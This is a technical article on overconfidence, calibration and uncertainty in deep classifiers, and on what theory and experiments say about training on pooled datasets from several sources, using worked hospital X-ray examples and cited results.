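# Training on large composite datasets to reduce overconfidence and uncertainty in deep networks

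## Overconfidence, uncertainty and the case for combining datasets

A deep neural network that classifies inputs gives each one a label and a probability that the label is correct, called the network's confidence. A medical imaging system, for instance, can send images to a physician when its confidence is low and classify the rest without review. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, warns that confident mistakes then become the dangerous ones, since no physician sees them. A network is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its average accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

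Deep networks are often overconfident, and this tends to be worst on inputs unlike their training data. One proposed remedy is to make the training data more varied by pooling several datasets into one composite dataset. Different groups collected these datasets for their own purposes, with different subjects, equipment and labelling rules. Developers hope the resulting network will be more robust, better calibrated and less uncertain. These are separate goals, although people often state them together, and understanding why requires knowing how a network produces its probabilities.

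### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. If a network choosing between cat, dog and fox gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts the scores to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is "cat", with a confidence of 0.67.

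Training adjusts the network to lower a loss. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The training label is "one-hot", meaning it puts probability 1 on a single class and 0 on the rest. If the picture shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.67, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. Doubling every score, to 4, 2 and 0, leaves the answer the same but raises the probability of "cat" to 0.87 and lowers the loss to 0.14. Doubling the scores again raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02. No finite scores bring the loss to zero, so training can always lower it a little further by spreading the scores apart.

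In expectation, this loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* before explaining what goes wrong in practice. If one blurred picture appeared ten times in the training set, seven times labelled "cat" and three times labelled "dog", the best probability for "cat" would be 0.7. But a training picture normally has only one label, and a large network can fit each picture separately. Once the network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. The higher confidence carries over to new pictures, on which the network still makes mistakes.

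Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network that they trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on the same pictures rose because the network's probabilities were getting worse.

### Calibration

A network is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

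$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this at every value of $p$ with a finite number of test examples. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, where each bin counts in proportion to its size:

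$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Take ten predictions and three bins of equal width:

| Bin | Confidences | Right answers | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
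|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.20, 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.064 |

The ECE is 0.050 + 0.010 + 0.064 = 0.124, or 12.4%. Over all ten predictions, average confidence is 0.624 and accuracy is 0.60, so the network is barely overconfident on average. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute value of each gap, so underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to the total instead of cancelling overconfidence in the highest. The bins are therefore needed to tell whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Researchers also define bins differently, some with equal widths and some with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

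The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them further apart. At $T = 2$, the scores 4, 2 and 0 from the example above become 2, 1 and 0 again, and the confidence drops from 0.87 to 0.67. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled data held back from training. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

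### What the early studies found

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a small five-layer network of an old design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer residual network (a design that made very deep networks trainable) had an ECE of 16.53%. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. ECE grew with the depth and width of the network. It was also higher in networks with batch normalization, a technique that stabilises training, and in networks with little weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these caused the miscalibration. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and on the image tasks it did better than methods with many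 more parameters. Penso still describes the method as widely adopted.

These results hold for test data of the same kind as the training data. Under distribution shift, the data a network receives in use differ from its training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changes as shift increases in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, including blurring, at five strengths each. The original labels stay valid because the distortions don't change which object a picture shows.

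Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the images became more distorted. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, kept expected calibration error (ECE) low only while the distortion was slight. Across all the distorted versions of ImageNet, the median ECE was 0.102 for a plain network, 0.072 for the same network after temperature scaling, and 0.032 for an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The upper-quartile values were 0.164, 0.129 and 0.053, respectively. When the task was predicting clicks on advertisements from data with artificially scrambled categories, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

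Ovadia and colleagues also gave networks inputs that belonged to none of the classes they were trained on, such as pictures of letters for a network trained only on digits. Most methods still produced high-confidence predictions. Recognising such inputs is a separate task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

Both studies are out of date in one respect, because *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found more recent image networks underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Overconfidence is therefore a frequent but not inevitable result of training deep networks, and a claim that a dataset "reduces overconfidence" makes sense only for a network that was overconfident to begin with.

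### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Tests that use distorted photographs, or letters in place of digits, are somewhat artificial. More often, a developer's training set lacks some of the people, animals or objects that users will show to the system. Li and Hoiem (2020) tested this situation in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*. They trained one network to tell cats from dogs on 29 breeds. When they showed it other breeds, it labelled two cats as dogs and a dog as a cat, each with confidence that rounds to 100.0%. Another network, trained to recognise gender from the faces of adults under 60, made mistakes with 99.3%, 99.8% and 99.9% confidence on faces outside that age range.

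Single pictures prove little, but Li and Hoiem also computed the error rate among answers given with at least 99% confidence. A calibrated network should be wrong on less than 1% of these.

| Task | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | Error, unfamiliar, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Ages 18 to 59 | Under 18, over 59 | 0.47% | 6.02% | 2.32% |
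| Cat or dog | 29 breeds | 8 other breeds | 0.39% | 5.25% | 2.21% |
| Animal group | Half the animal classes | The other half | 1.34% | 8.70% | 2.57% |
| Objects present | One photo collection | A similar collection | 0.22% | 0.55% | 0.52% |

In the gender task, a 99%-confident answer was about twelve times more likely to be wrong for an unfamiliar age group than for a familiar one. Temperature scaling more than halved the rate of confident errors in the first three tasks but left it above 2%. It corrected none of the wrong answers, so the gender network misclassified 14.7% of the unfamiliar faces both before and after scaling. The fitted temperature was too low for the unfamiliar pictures because Li and Hoiem, like most developers, fitted it on familiar ones.

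Their explanation is that training shapes the probability of each label given an input, but only for inputs that occur in the training data. For other inputs, training does not constrain the network's output, which may well be extreme.

In the objects task, the familiar and unfamiliar images come from two separate datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, whose makers both drew on the photo site Flickr in similar ways. Changing the dataset hardly affected confidence. Separate datasets can contain much the same kinds of images, and combining them would then do little to help with inputs unlike those in either.

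### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network's predictions can be uncertain for two different reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because the input does not determine the answer. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht et al., 2026) gives the example of predicting from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Among houses with the same price and area, many sell within a month and many don't, so a million more records of price and area would not help. Adding location would help, but that changes the input.

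Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could remove it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) paraphrases it as "I do not know because I have not experienced it." Many classifiers can fit the same training data equally well but disagree about inputs the data do not cover. New examples from the uncovered region rule out some of those classifiers.

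Heiss and colleagues compare the two kinds of uncertainty to visiting several doctors. The patient is left unsure if every doctor says the symptoms allow no diagnosis, or if each gives a firm diagnosis that contradicts the others. The first case corresponds to four networks that all give an answer a probability of 0.5, and the second to two networks that give it 0.99 and two that give it 0.01. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the average alone cannot distinguish them, but the sources of its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, can. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. In the first, all of it comes from uncertainty within the individual networks. In the second, only 0.08 bits do, and the remaining 0.92 come from disagreement between them.

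For this reason, researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty from ensemble disagreement, which is how much separately trained networks differ on the same input. This estimate can be too low, because networks with the same design and training data can all give the same wrong answer.

Of the two kinds of uncertainty, only epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal trained vision models on increasingly large subsets of a dataset and found that epistemic uncertainty fell while aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. Epistemic uncertainty rose again on test images far from the training data. A single network's softmax confidence does not reliably follow this pattern. Heiss and colleagues point out that, even after calibration, it is often too high far from the training data and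 too low close to it, and the two errors cancel in the average. Using one temperature for all inputs cannot fix this because it moves every confidence in the same direction.

### The case for a composite dataset

Each dataset in a composite dataset is called a source. MSeg (Lambert, Liu et al., 2021), a well-known composite dataset, combines seven collections of street, indoor and everyday scenes because no single one represents the visual world.

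Combining datasets can add labelled examples where a single dataset has none. Suppose a hospital trains a network on its own chest X-rays, all of adults and all from one make of machine. These data do not determine the network's output for a child or for an image from another make. If a second hospital contributes X-rays of children and a third contributes images from the other make, networks that could previously disagree on such cases have to fit the same labels. The combined data may also improve the network's performance at a fourth hospital that contributed nothing. If most of the sick patients at the first hospital were X-rayed on one particular machine, a network can lower its loss by recognising that machine. Once the data include hospitals where machine and illness are unrelated, relying on this shortcut increases the loss overall.

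By this argument, the variety of the examples should help more than their number. *LUMA* (2024), a benchmark for studying uncertainty, likewise assumes that, for a fixed number of examples, more diverse ones carry more information and should reduce epistemic uncertainty. Pooling datasets usually increases both number and variety, so a fair test of variety has to hold the number constant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that the new examples should be plausible inputs for the task. This restriction is sensible because covering a region where no real input will fall is wasted effort.

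The argument also has weaknesses. It applies only to the kinds of data that the sources cover. Sources with different labelling rules can label similar images differently, which adds confusion that no single source had. Pooling also leaves the loss function unchanged. A network large enough to fit one source may fit all of them, after which it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. A related proposal, pretraining on one very large general dataset, relies on much the same reasoning, but success with a single source does not show that combining several works.

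### Three claims

The proposal contains three claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. The accuracy claim: a network trained on a composite dataset makes fewer errors on kinds of data that it has not seen.
2. The calibration claim: its confidence matches its accuracy more closely, under distribution shift as well as on familiar data.
3. The uncertainty claim: it has less epistemic uncertainty, which in practice usually means that separately trained networks disagree less.

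Calibration can be perfect where knowledge is almost absent. Imagine a town where it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Her implied answer is always "no rain", with 70% confidence, and she is right on 70% of days. Her ECE is zero. A second forecaster says 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one. He is never on the wrong side, but his confidence is 80% and his accuracy 100%, so his ECE is 0.2. Ovadia and colleagues note this defect of ECE and report other measures beside it. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. It has three components:

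$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty here is how much the weather itself varies, which in this town is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, and reliability is the calibration error. The first forecaster scores 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21. The second scores 0.21 − 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.04. Lower is better, so the second forecaster is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

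Accuracy and calibration do not always improve together in real networks either. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network was more accurate than their five-layer one but much worse calibrated. In Li and Hoiem's tests, temperature scaling improved calibration without increasing accuracy. Neither result justifies inferring the calibration claim from the accuracy claim, or vice versa.

Reducing overconfidence and reducing uncertainty can call for opposite changes in confidence. If accuracy does not change, reducing overconfidence means lowering confidence, whereas reducing epistemic uncertainty justifies raising it. Suppose a network is right on 70% of a new hospital's X-rays, with an average confidence of 85%. Temperature scaling, fitted on some of that hospital's images, could lower the confidence to 70%. Training on more sources might instead raise accuracy to 85% and leave confidence unchanged,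 which would also close the gap. But it might equally raise accuracy to 80% and confidence to 95%. The networks in an ensemble might then disagree less, but overconfidence would still be 15 percentage points. In the worst case, separately trained networks come to agree on the same wrong answers. Their disagreement falls, which lowers the estimated uncertainty, but overconfidence gets worse because average confidence rises while accuracy stays at 70%.

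## What theory predicts for a network trained on a mixture of sources

Theory predicts exactly what training on a composite dataset should produce if the data is unlimited and the network can represent any function. The result depends on whether the sources label similar inputs the same way and whether an input shows which source it came from. No real training run has unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, but assuming both separates the problems that more data would solve from those that would remain.

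### The best possible predictor

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that giving the true probability leads to the lowest loss on average. Suppose the network has to judge whether a patient is ill, and a fraction $\eta$ of the patients whose X-rays look like $x$ are ill. If the network gives illness a probability of $q$, its expected loss is

$$L(q) = -\eta \ln q - (1-\eta)\ln(1-q)$$

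The derivative, $-\eta/q + (1-\eta)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = \eta$. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore outputs the true probability for every input, which makes it calibrated.

A network can be calibrated without reaching this optimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for a group of patients of whom 80% are ill. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the expected loss on this group from 0.545 to 0.500. A few extra layers could make that replacement, so a well-trained deep network should already have made it, though Błasiok and colleagues offer this inference as a heuristic. Later work on semantic calibration extends the idea to the meaning of language models'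 answers.

Less flexible models can give wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. Logistic regression, for example, passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. In one example from Błasiok and colleagues, the input is a number between −3 and 3. Everything below −1 belongs to one class, everything above 1 to the other, and the two are equally common in between. The correct output between −1 and 1 is therefore 0.5, but the fitted curve slopes there, so most of its outputs in that range are too extreme.

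All of this concerns the loss on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training set. The two can differ greatly when a network fits a small dataset completely, and Błasiok and colleagues think this gap is why the networks that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident. On a massive dataset, the two losses are nearly equal. Pooling sources may help simply by supplying more data, but a single source as large as the pool would help in the same way.

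### The formula for a mixture

Suppose source $i$ supplies a share $\pi_i$ of the training examples. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in that source, and $p_i(y \mid x)$ the probability that $x$ has label $y$ there. In the pooled data, the probability of drawing $x$ with label $y$ is the sum of $\pi_i\, p_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x)$ over the sources. Dividing by the total probability of $x$ gives the optimum:

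$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\pi_i\, p_i(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(x)}$$

The weight $w_i(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from source $i$, which can differ greatly from that source's share of the data. Suppose a general hospital supplies 80% of the X-rays, of which 1% show children, and a second hospital supplies 20%, of which 16% show children. Children's X-rays from the general hospital then make up 0.8% of the data, and those from the second hospital make up 3.2%, so the second hospital's weight for a typical child's X-ray is 0.8.

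*Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) derives weights of this form for a different problem, that of combining ready-made predictors, one per source, when privacy or storage limits prevent pooling the data. Averaging the predictors with fixed weights can fail even in very simple problems, because each predictor keeps the same weight on inputs it never trained on. If the weights depend on the input and the sources share one labelling rule, a single combination does almost as well on any mixture of the sources as each predictor does on its own source. This guarantee covers loss and does not separately establish calibration.

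### Sources that share a labelling rule

If $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the same in every source, the weights drop out of the formula because they add up to 1, and the optimum for the pool is also the optimum for each source. It is calibrated at every contributing hospital, and at any new hospital that differs only in how often it sees each kind of X-ray already in the pool, a difference known as covariate shift.

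The case for a composite dataset is strongest here, because each source can fill gaps in the others without contradicting them. But for inputs that a hospital already covers well, the extra sources don't change the optimum. Their only possible benefit is to help a network with limited data get closer to it.

Hoffman and colleagues consider it reasonable in many tasks to assume that sources share a labelling rule, since a picture of a dog shows a dog in any collection. The assumption is less safe for medical data. The labelling rule in the formula is the probability of the label given the input, and this can differ between two hospitals even if they diagnose in exactly the same way. For example, a faint shadow on an X-ray is more likely to mean tuberculosis where tuberculosis is common.

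### Sources that disagree, when the input shows its source

Suppose two hospitals label similar X-rays differently, but each prints its own marks on the film. For any X-ray, the weight is then 1 for the hospital it came from and 0 for the other. The network can learn both labeling rules and apply the right one to each X-ray, which makes it calibrated at both hospitals.

A network can be close to calibrated on each source even if its inputs only partly reveal which source an example came from. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) concerns groups of people within one dataset, but its mathematics applies equally to sources. It shows that if a predictor's loss is close to that of an ideal predictor that also receives each person's group as an input, its average calibration error within the groups must be small. In one experiment, logistic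 regression predicted which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The predictions were close to calibrated for each gender and race, and only slightly less so when the model did not receive the group as an input. Other features can partly reveal a person's group, much as image quality can partly reveal a hospital.

But a network that recognises its sources may fail on data from a new one. A third hospital might use the same brand of film as the first but follow the second's diagnostic standards. The network would then wrongly apply the first hospital's standards, and measuring its calibration at the two original hospitals would not reveal the error.

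### Sources that disagree, when the source is hidden

Now take away the marks. Hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of a certain kind of X-ray, and nothing in the image distinguishes one hospital's from the other's. At A, 90% of these patients are ill. At B, 50% are. The formula gives

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

The network answers "ill" with 70% confidence. It is right 70% of the time on the pooled data, so it is perfectly calibrated there. But it is right 90% of the time at A, where it is underconfident by 20 percentage points, and 50% of the time at B, where it is overconfident by the same amount.

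More X-rays from A and B would not change this. Separately trained networks would all converge on 0.7, so ensemble disagreement would fall to zero. The remaining uncertainty about which hospital an image came from is aleatoric, and only changing the input, for example by adding the hospital's name, would remove it. Training on a composite dataset can therefore eliminate the estimated epistemic uncertainty and calibrate the network on the pooled data, yet leave it miscalibrated at every hospital that uses it.

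Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much the missing information increases the loss. With squared error as the loss, a predictor that receives the hospital as an input has an average loss of 0.17 in this example, and one that always outputs 0.7 has a loss of 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two true rates, 0.9 and 0.5. More data or a more flexible network would not remove it.

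Temperature scaling cannot correct the error either. A temperature fitted on the pooled data would leave an output of 0.7 unchanged, while one fitted on B's data would move it closer to 0.5 and increase the underconfidence at A. Using a separate temperature for each source, as in multi-domain temperature scaling, works only if the system can identify which source an input belongs to.

Changing the proportions of the mixture moves the error from one hospital to the other. If A supplies 90% of these X-rays, the output becomes 0.86, which is nearly right for A and far too high for B. Developers often base these proportions on the sizes of the available datasets, and so unintentionally decide which users will get the worse probabilities.

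An alternative is to minimise the loss on whichever source has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over the pool. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) shows that the best predictor under this objective is the one suited to the most unpredictable distribution among the sources and their mixtures. In the example, that distribution is hospital B, where the probability of illness is 0.5. The network should therefore output 0.5, which is calibrated at B but 0.4 too low at A.

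| Training | Output | At A (true rate 0.9) | At B (true rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal shares | 0.70 | 0.20 too low | 0.20 too high |
| Pooled, nine in ten from A | 0.86 | 0.04 too low | 0.36 too high |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 0.50 | 0.40 too low | Correct |

Verma and colleagues also give an upper bound on the calibration error at the other sources, equal to the difference in unpredictability. Under squared error this bound is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the error at A, 0.4 squared, equals it. They warn that if hospitals train a joint predictor this way, the same output may mean something different at each hospital. A doctor at A who orders further tests whenever the risk is above 60% would order none for these patients, although nine in ten of them are ill.

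### A source that was never in the mixture

The formula does not cover a hospital that contributed no data. If the hospital shares the others' labelling rule and its X-rays resemble theirs, the shift is a covariate shift and the optimum remains calibrated. If its X-rays are unlike any in the pool, training does not determine the network's output on them, as in Li and Hoiem's experiments. If its X-rays look familiar but it labels them by a different rule, data from other hospitals cannot reveal that rule.

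A guarantee is also easy to prove when the network is calibrated on each source separately and the new hospital's patients are a mixture of the patients at the old ones. Among patients with an output of 0.8, 80% are ill at every source, so 80% are ill in any mixture. Calibration on the pool alone does not provide this guarantee. In the earlier example, the pooled network outputs 0.7, but if a quarter of the new hospital's patients resemble those at A and three quarters resemble those at B, the true rate is 0.6.

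Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, asked whether calibration on each source guarantees anything about data that is not a mixture of those sources. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for some patients at two hospitals, of whom 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, the pooled data show no calibration error at that output. But the features that produce the output evidently relate to illness differently at the two hospitals, and may relate to it differently again at a third. Wald and colleagues call such features spurious. Marks that technicians put on X-rays are one example, whereas the visible signs of an infection have a stable relationship to illness.

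Their main theorem says that calibration on enough sources forces a classifier to ignore the spurious features. It rests on these assumptions:

- The share of ill patients is the same in every source.
- Among the ill and among the healthy, the features follow normal distributions. Those of the stable features are the same everywhere, and those of the spurious features vary from source to source.
- The classifier is linear: it adds up the features with fixed weights and turns the sum into a probability.
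- It is exactly calibrated on each training source, with unlimited data.
- There are more than twice as many sources as spurious features, and the sources do not happen to line up in a special way that makes some of them redundant.

The classifier must then give every spurious feature a weight of zero, and it will be calibrated on any new source of the same type. The proof relies on the fact that calibration of a linear classifier fixes the ratio of the gap between the average scores of ill and healthy patients to the spread of scores within each group. This ratio has to be the same in every source. A weight on a spurious feature changes the ratio differently in each source, so every extra source adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. With enough equations, only zero weights on the spurious features satisfy them all. Wald and colleagues prove a similar result for predicting a number,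 where the causes of the outcome may be more common in some sources than in others.

The theorem does not guarantee a useful classifier, because one that always outputs the overall share of ill patients would also satisfy it. The number of sources is another problem, since by this count the seven collections in MSeg would suffice for only three spurious features, and photographs surely contain many more. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the requirement of "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical in general.

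Unlike the linear models in the theorem, a deep network can recognise each hospital by its marks and be calibrated at every hospital while depending entirely on those marks, as in the earlier case of sources that disagree openly. Calibration on each source is then no evidence that the network ignores spurious features. Wald and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation for their methods, not as a full justification, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

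Wald and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks that had already been trained on several sources. They adjusted the networks on held-out data in three ways. Two fit a rising curve that converts the network's outputs into better probabilities, one for the pooled data and the other for the source with the largest error. The third, CLOvE, trains new upper layers with a penalty on the calibration error of each source. The table gives accuracy on sources that were not in the training data, averaged over four runs.

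| Adjustment | Tumour tissue, unseen hospital | Land use in satellite images, worst unseen region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 32.6% |
| Curve fitted to pooled data | 71.2% | 33.1% |
| Curve fitted to the worst source | 71.2% | 37.2% |
| CLOvE | 75.8% | 44.2% |

Accounting for individual sources helped with the satellite images. With the tumour tissue, the two curves did equally well, and the unadjusted network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs. CLOvE did best on both tasks, though some of its gain may come from the additional training. The results support the accuracy claim for networks calibrated source by source, but they do not show whether those networks' confidence matched their accuracy at the unseen hospital, which the calibration claim requires.

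### Multicalibration

Calibrating a network on each source as a whole does not ensure that it is calibrated on groups within the source, such as elderly patients or images from portable machines. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a predictor be calibrated on many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Fairness researchers introduced it in 2018 for groups that a program can identify from the input.

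Multicalibration offers another route to unfamiliar data. Let $r(x)$ be the number of times more common $x$ is at a new hospital than in the training data. Among inputs with an output of $v$, the average error at the new hospital is then proportional to an average over the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[\, r(X)\,(Y - v) \;\big|\; f(X) = v \,\bigr]$$

Here $f(X)$ is the predictor's output and $Y$ is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. A multicalibrated predictor makes such averages zero for every weighting in a collection. If $r$ is in that collection, the predictor is calibrated at the new hospital, even though nobody knew about that hospital during training. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind, with an error term for when $r$ is outside the collection.

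*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that minimising a proper loss is enough to produce multicalibration for many families of predictors, so developers may not need a special procedure. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the calibration claim, because it suggests that a large network trained on varied data could be calibrated on many groups that nobody had listed, and therefore on new combinations of them.

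However, the argument assumes covariate shift, meaning that the relation between input and label is the same in the old data and the new. *HappyMap* (2023), which extends these guarantees to other kinds of prediction, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption fails for hospitals A and B. Because their X-rays look alike, no group defined by the image separates them, so a constant output of 0.7 is perfectly multicalibrated with respect to all such groups but still wrong by 0.2 at both hospitals.

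### Limited samples

Real networks train on finite datasets, often until they fit every example. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (Zhao, Chen and Oymak, 2020) examines how dataset size and label errors affect confidence under these conditions.

The theorem on size describes a problem with only three possible inputs. Two are common, point in opposite directions and have opposite labels. The third is rare and lies at 45 degrees to the first, but has the same label as the second. A training set of $n$ examples has at most a 5% chance of containing the rare input, because it occurs on average once in every $20n$ draws.

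A linear classifier trained on only the two common inputs places the boundary between them. The rare input falls on the wrong side, well away from the boundary. Training then pushes the classifier's scores as far apart as the developer's limit on its weights allows. If the limit is loose enough, the classifier's confidence is close to 100% on all three inputs, including the one it gets wrong. A much larger training set very probably contains the rare input, and the classifier then gets all three right with equally high confidence. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for $30n$ examples, but their proof uses $50n$. With $30n$, the chance of including the rare input would be about 78%, below the 90% stated in the theorem.

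Extra data removes the overconfidence here by raising accuracy while confidence stays the same. The small dataset has no example of the rare input, and very few examples from a second source where that input is common could supply one. This supports the argument that variety matters more than the number of examples. However, the theorem shows only that such problems exist, and the effect is small. With $n = 100$, the overconfident classifier is wrong on one input in 2,000.

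The effect was much larger when Zhao and colleagues trained a deep network on CIFAR-100. The network was more overconfident with 50 labelled pictures per class than with the standard 500, mainly because its accuracy was much lower. In another run, they reduced only half the classes to 50 pictures. Accuracy was 39.6% on the small classes, with an average confidence of 72.8%. On the full classes, accuracy was 84.1% and average confidence was 90.9%. Confidence fell where data were scarce, but by far less than accuracy. A composite dataset in which some classes come only from a small source could well show the same pattern.

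### Noisy labels

Errors in the training labels have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a problem with two equally common inputs, one for each class. Suppose annotators mislabel a fraction $p_+$ of the training examples in one class and $p_-$ in the other, and the test labels are wrong with probability $p_{\text{test}}$, where all three values are below one half. With unlimited data, a linear classifier's confidence is $1 - p_+$ on one input and $1 - p_-$ on the other, and its accuracy is $1 - p_{\text{test}}$ on both. If 30% of the training labels in each class and 5% of the test labels are wrong, the classifier has 70% confidence and 95% accuracy.

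If a classifier is trained on equal amounts of data from a source with perfect labels and a source with 30% label errors, the mixture formula gives an optimal confidence of 85%. On perfectly labelled test data the classifier is always right, so it is underconfident by 15 percentage points.

The CIFAR-100 experiments are consistent with the theory. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted each training label with 30% probability, the network became underconfident on clean test images. When they did this for only half the classes, the network was underconfident on those classes (62.7% confidence, 68.9% accuracy) and slightly overconfident on the clean ones (78.1% confidence, 76.8% accuracy).

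Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to stopping training before the network has fitted all the wrong labels. The network trained entirely on noisy labels reached its best validation accuracy after 61 passes through the data, compared with 172 for the network trained on clean labels. If training continued until the network had memorised the wrong labels, it would eventually become nearly certain of everything and be overconfident again.

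Overconfidence may therefore fall after pooling because the network learned something from the extra sources, or because their labels conflict with the others and lower its confidence. Only accuracy on clean test labels can distinguish the two explanations.

### Calibrating each class separately

A single temperature cannot correct a network that is underconfident on some classes and overconfident on others. Zhao and colleagues propose class-wise temperature scaling, which groups the held-out examples by predicted class and fits a temperature to each group, leaving the network's answers unchanged. The table compares it with ordinary temperature scaling and with vector scaling, which adjusts each class's score separately and can change the answers. Half the classes had 30% label noise in training.

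| Method | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: worst class | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78% | 36.83% | 6.50% | 21.09% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.64% | 32.74% | 3.69% | 13.85% |
| Class-wise temperature scaling | 3.21% | 23.70% | 1.19% | 5.46% |
| Vector scaling | 3.26% | 18.30% | 1.31% | 4.37% |

On CIFAR-100, a network with an overall ECE under 4% had an ECE of nearly 37% on its worst predicted class. Class-wise scaling reduced the worst-class ECE by about a third on CIFAR-100 and about three quarters on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues think CIFAR-10 benefited more because it is easier to overfit. Another likely reason is that they had 500 held-out images for each CIFAR-10 class and only 50 for each CIFAR-100 class. Their theory predicts larger errors when each temperature is fitted to fewer examples.

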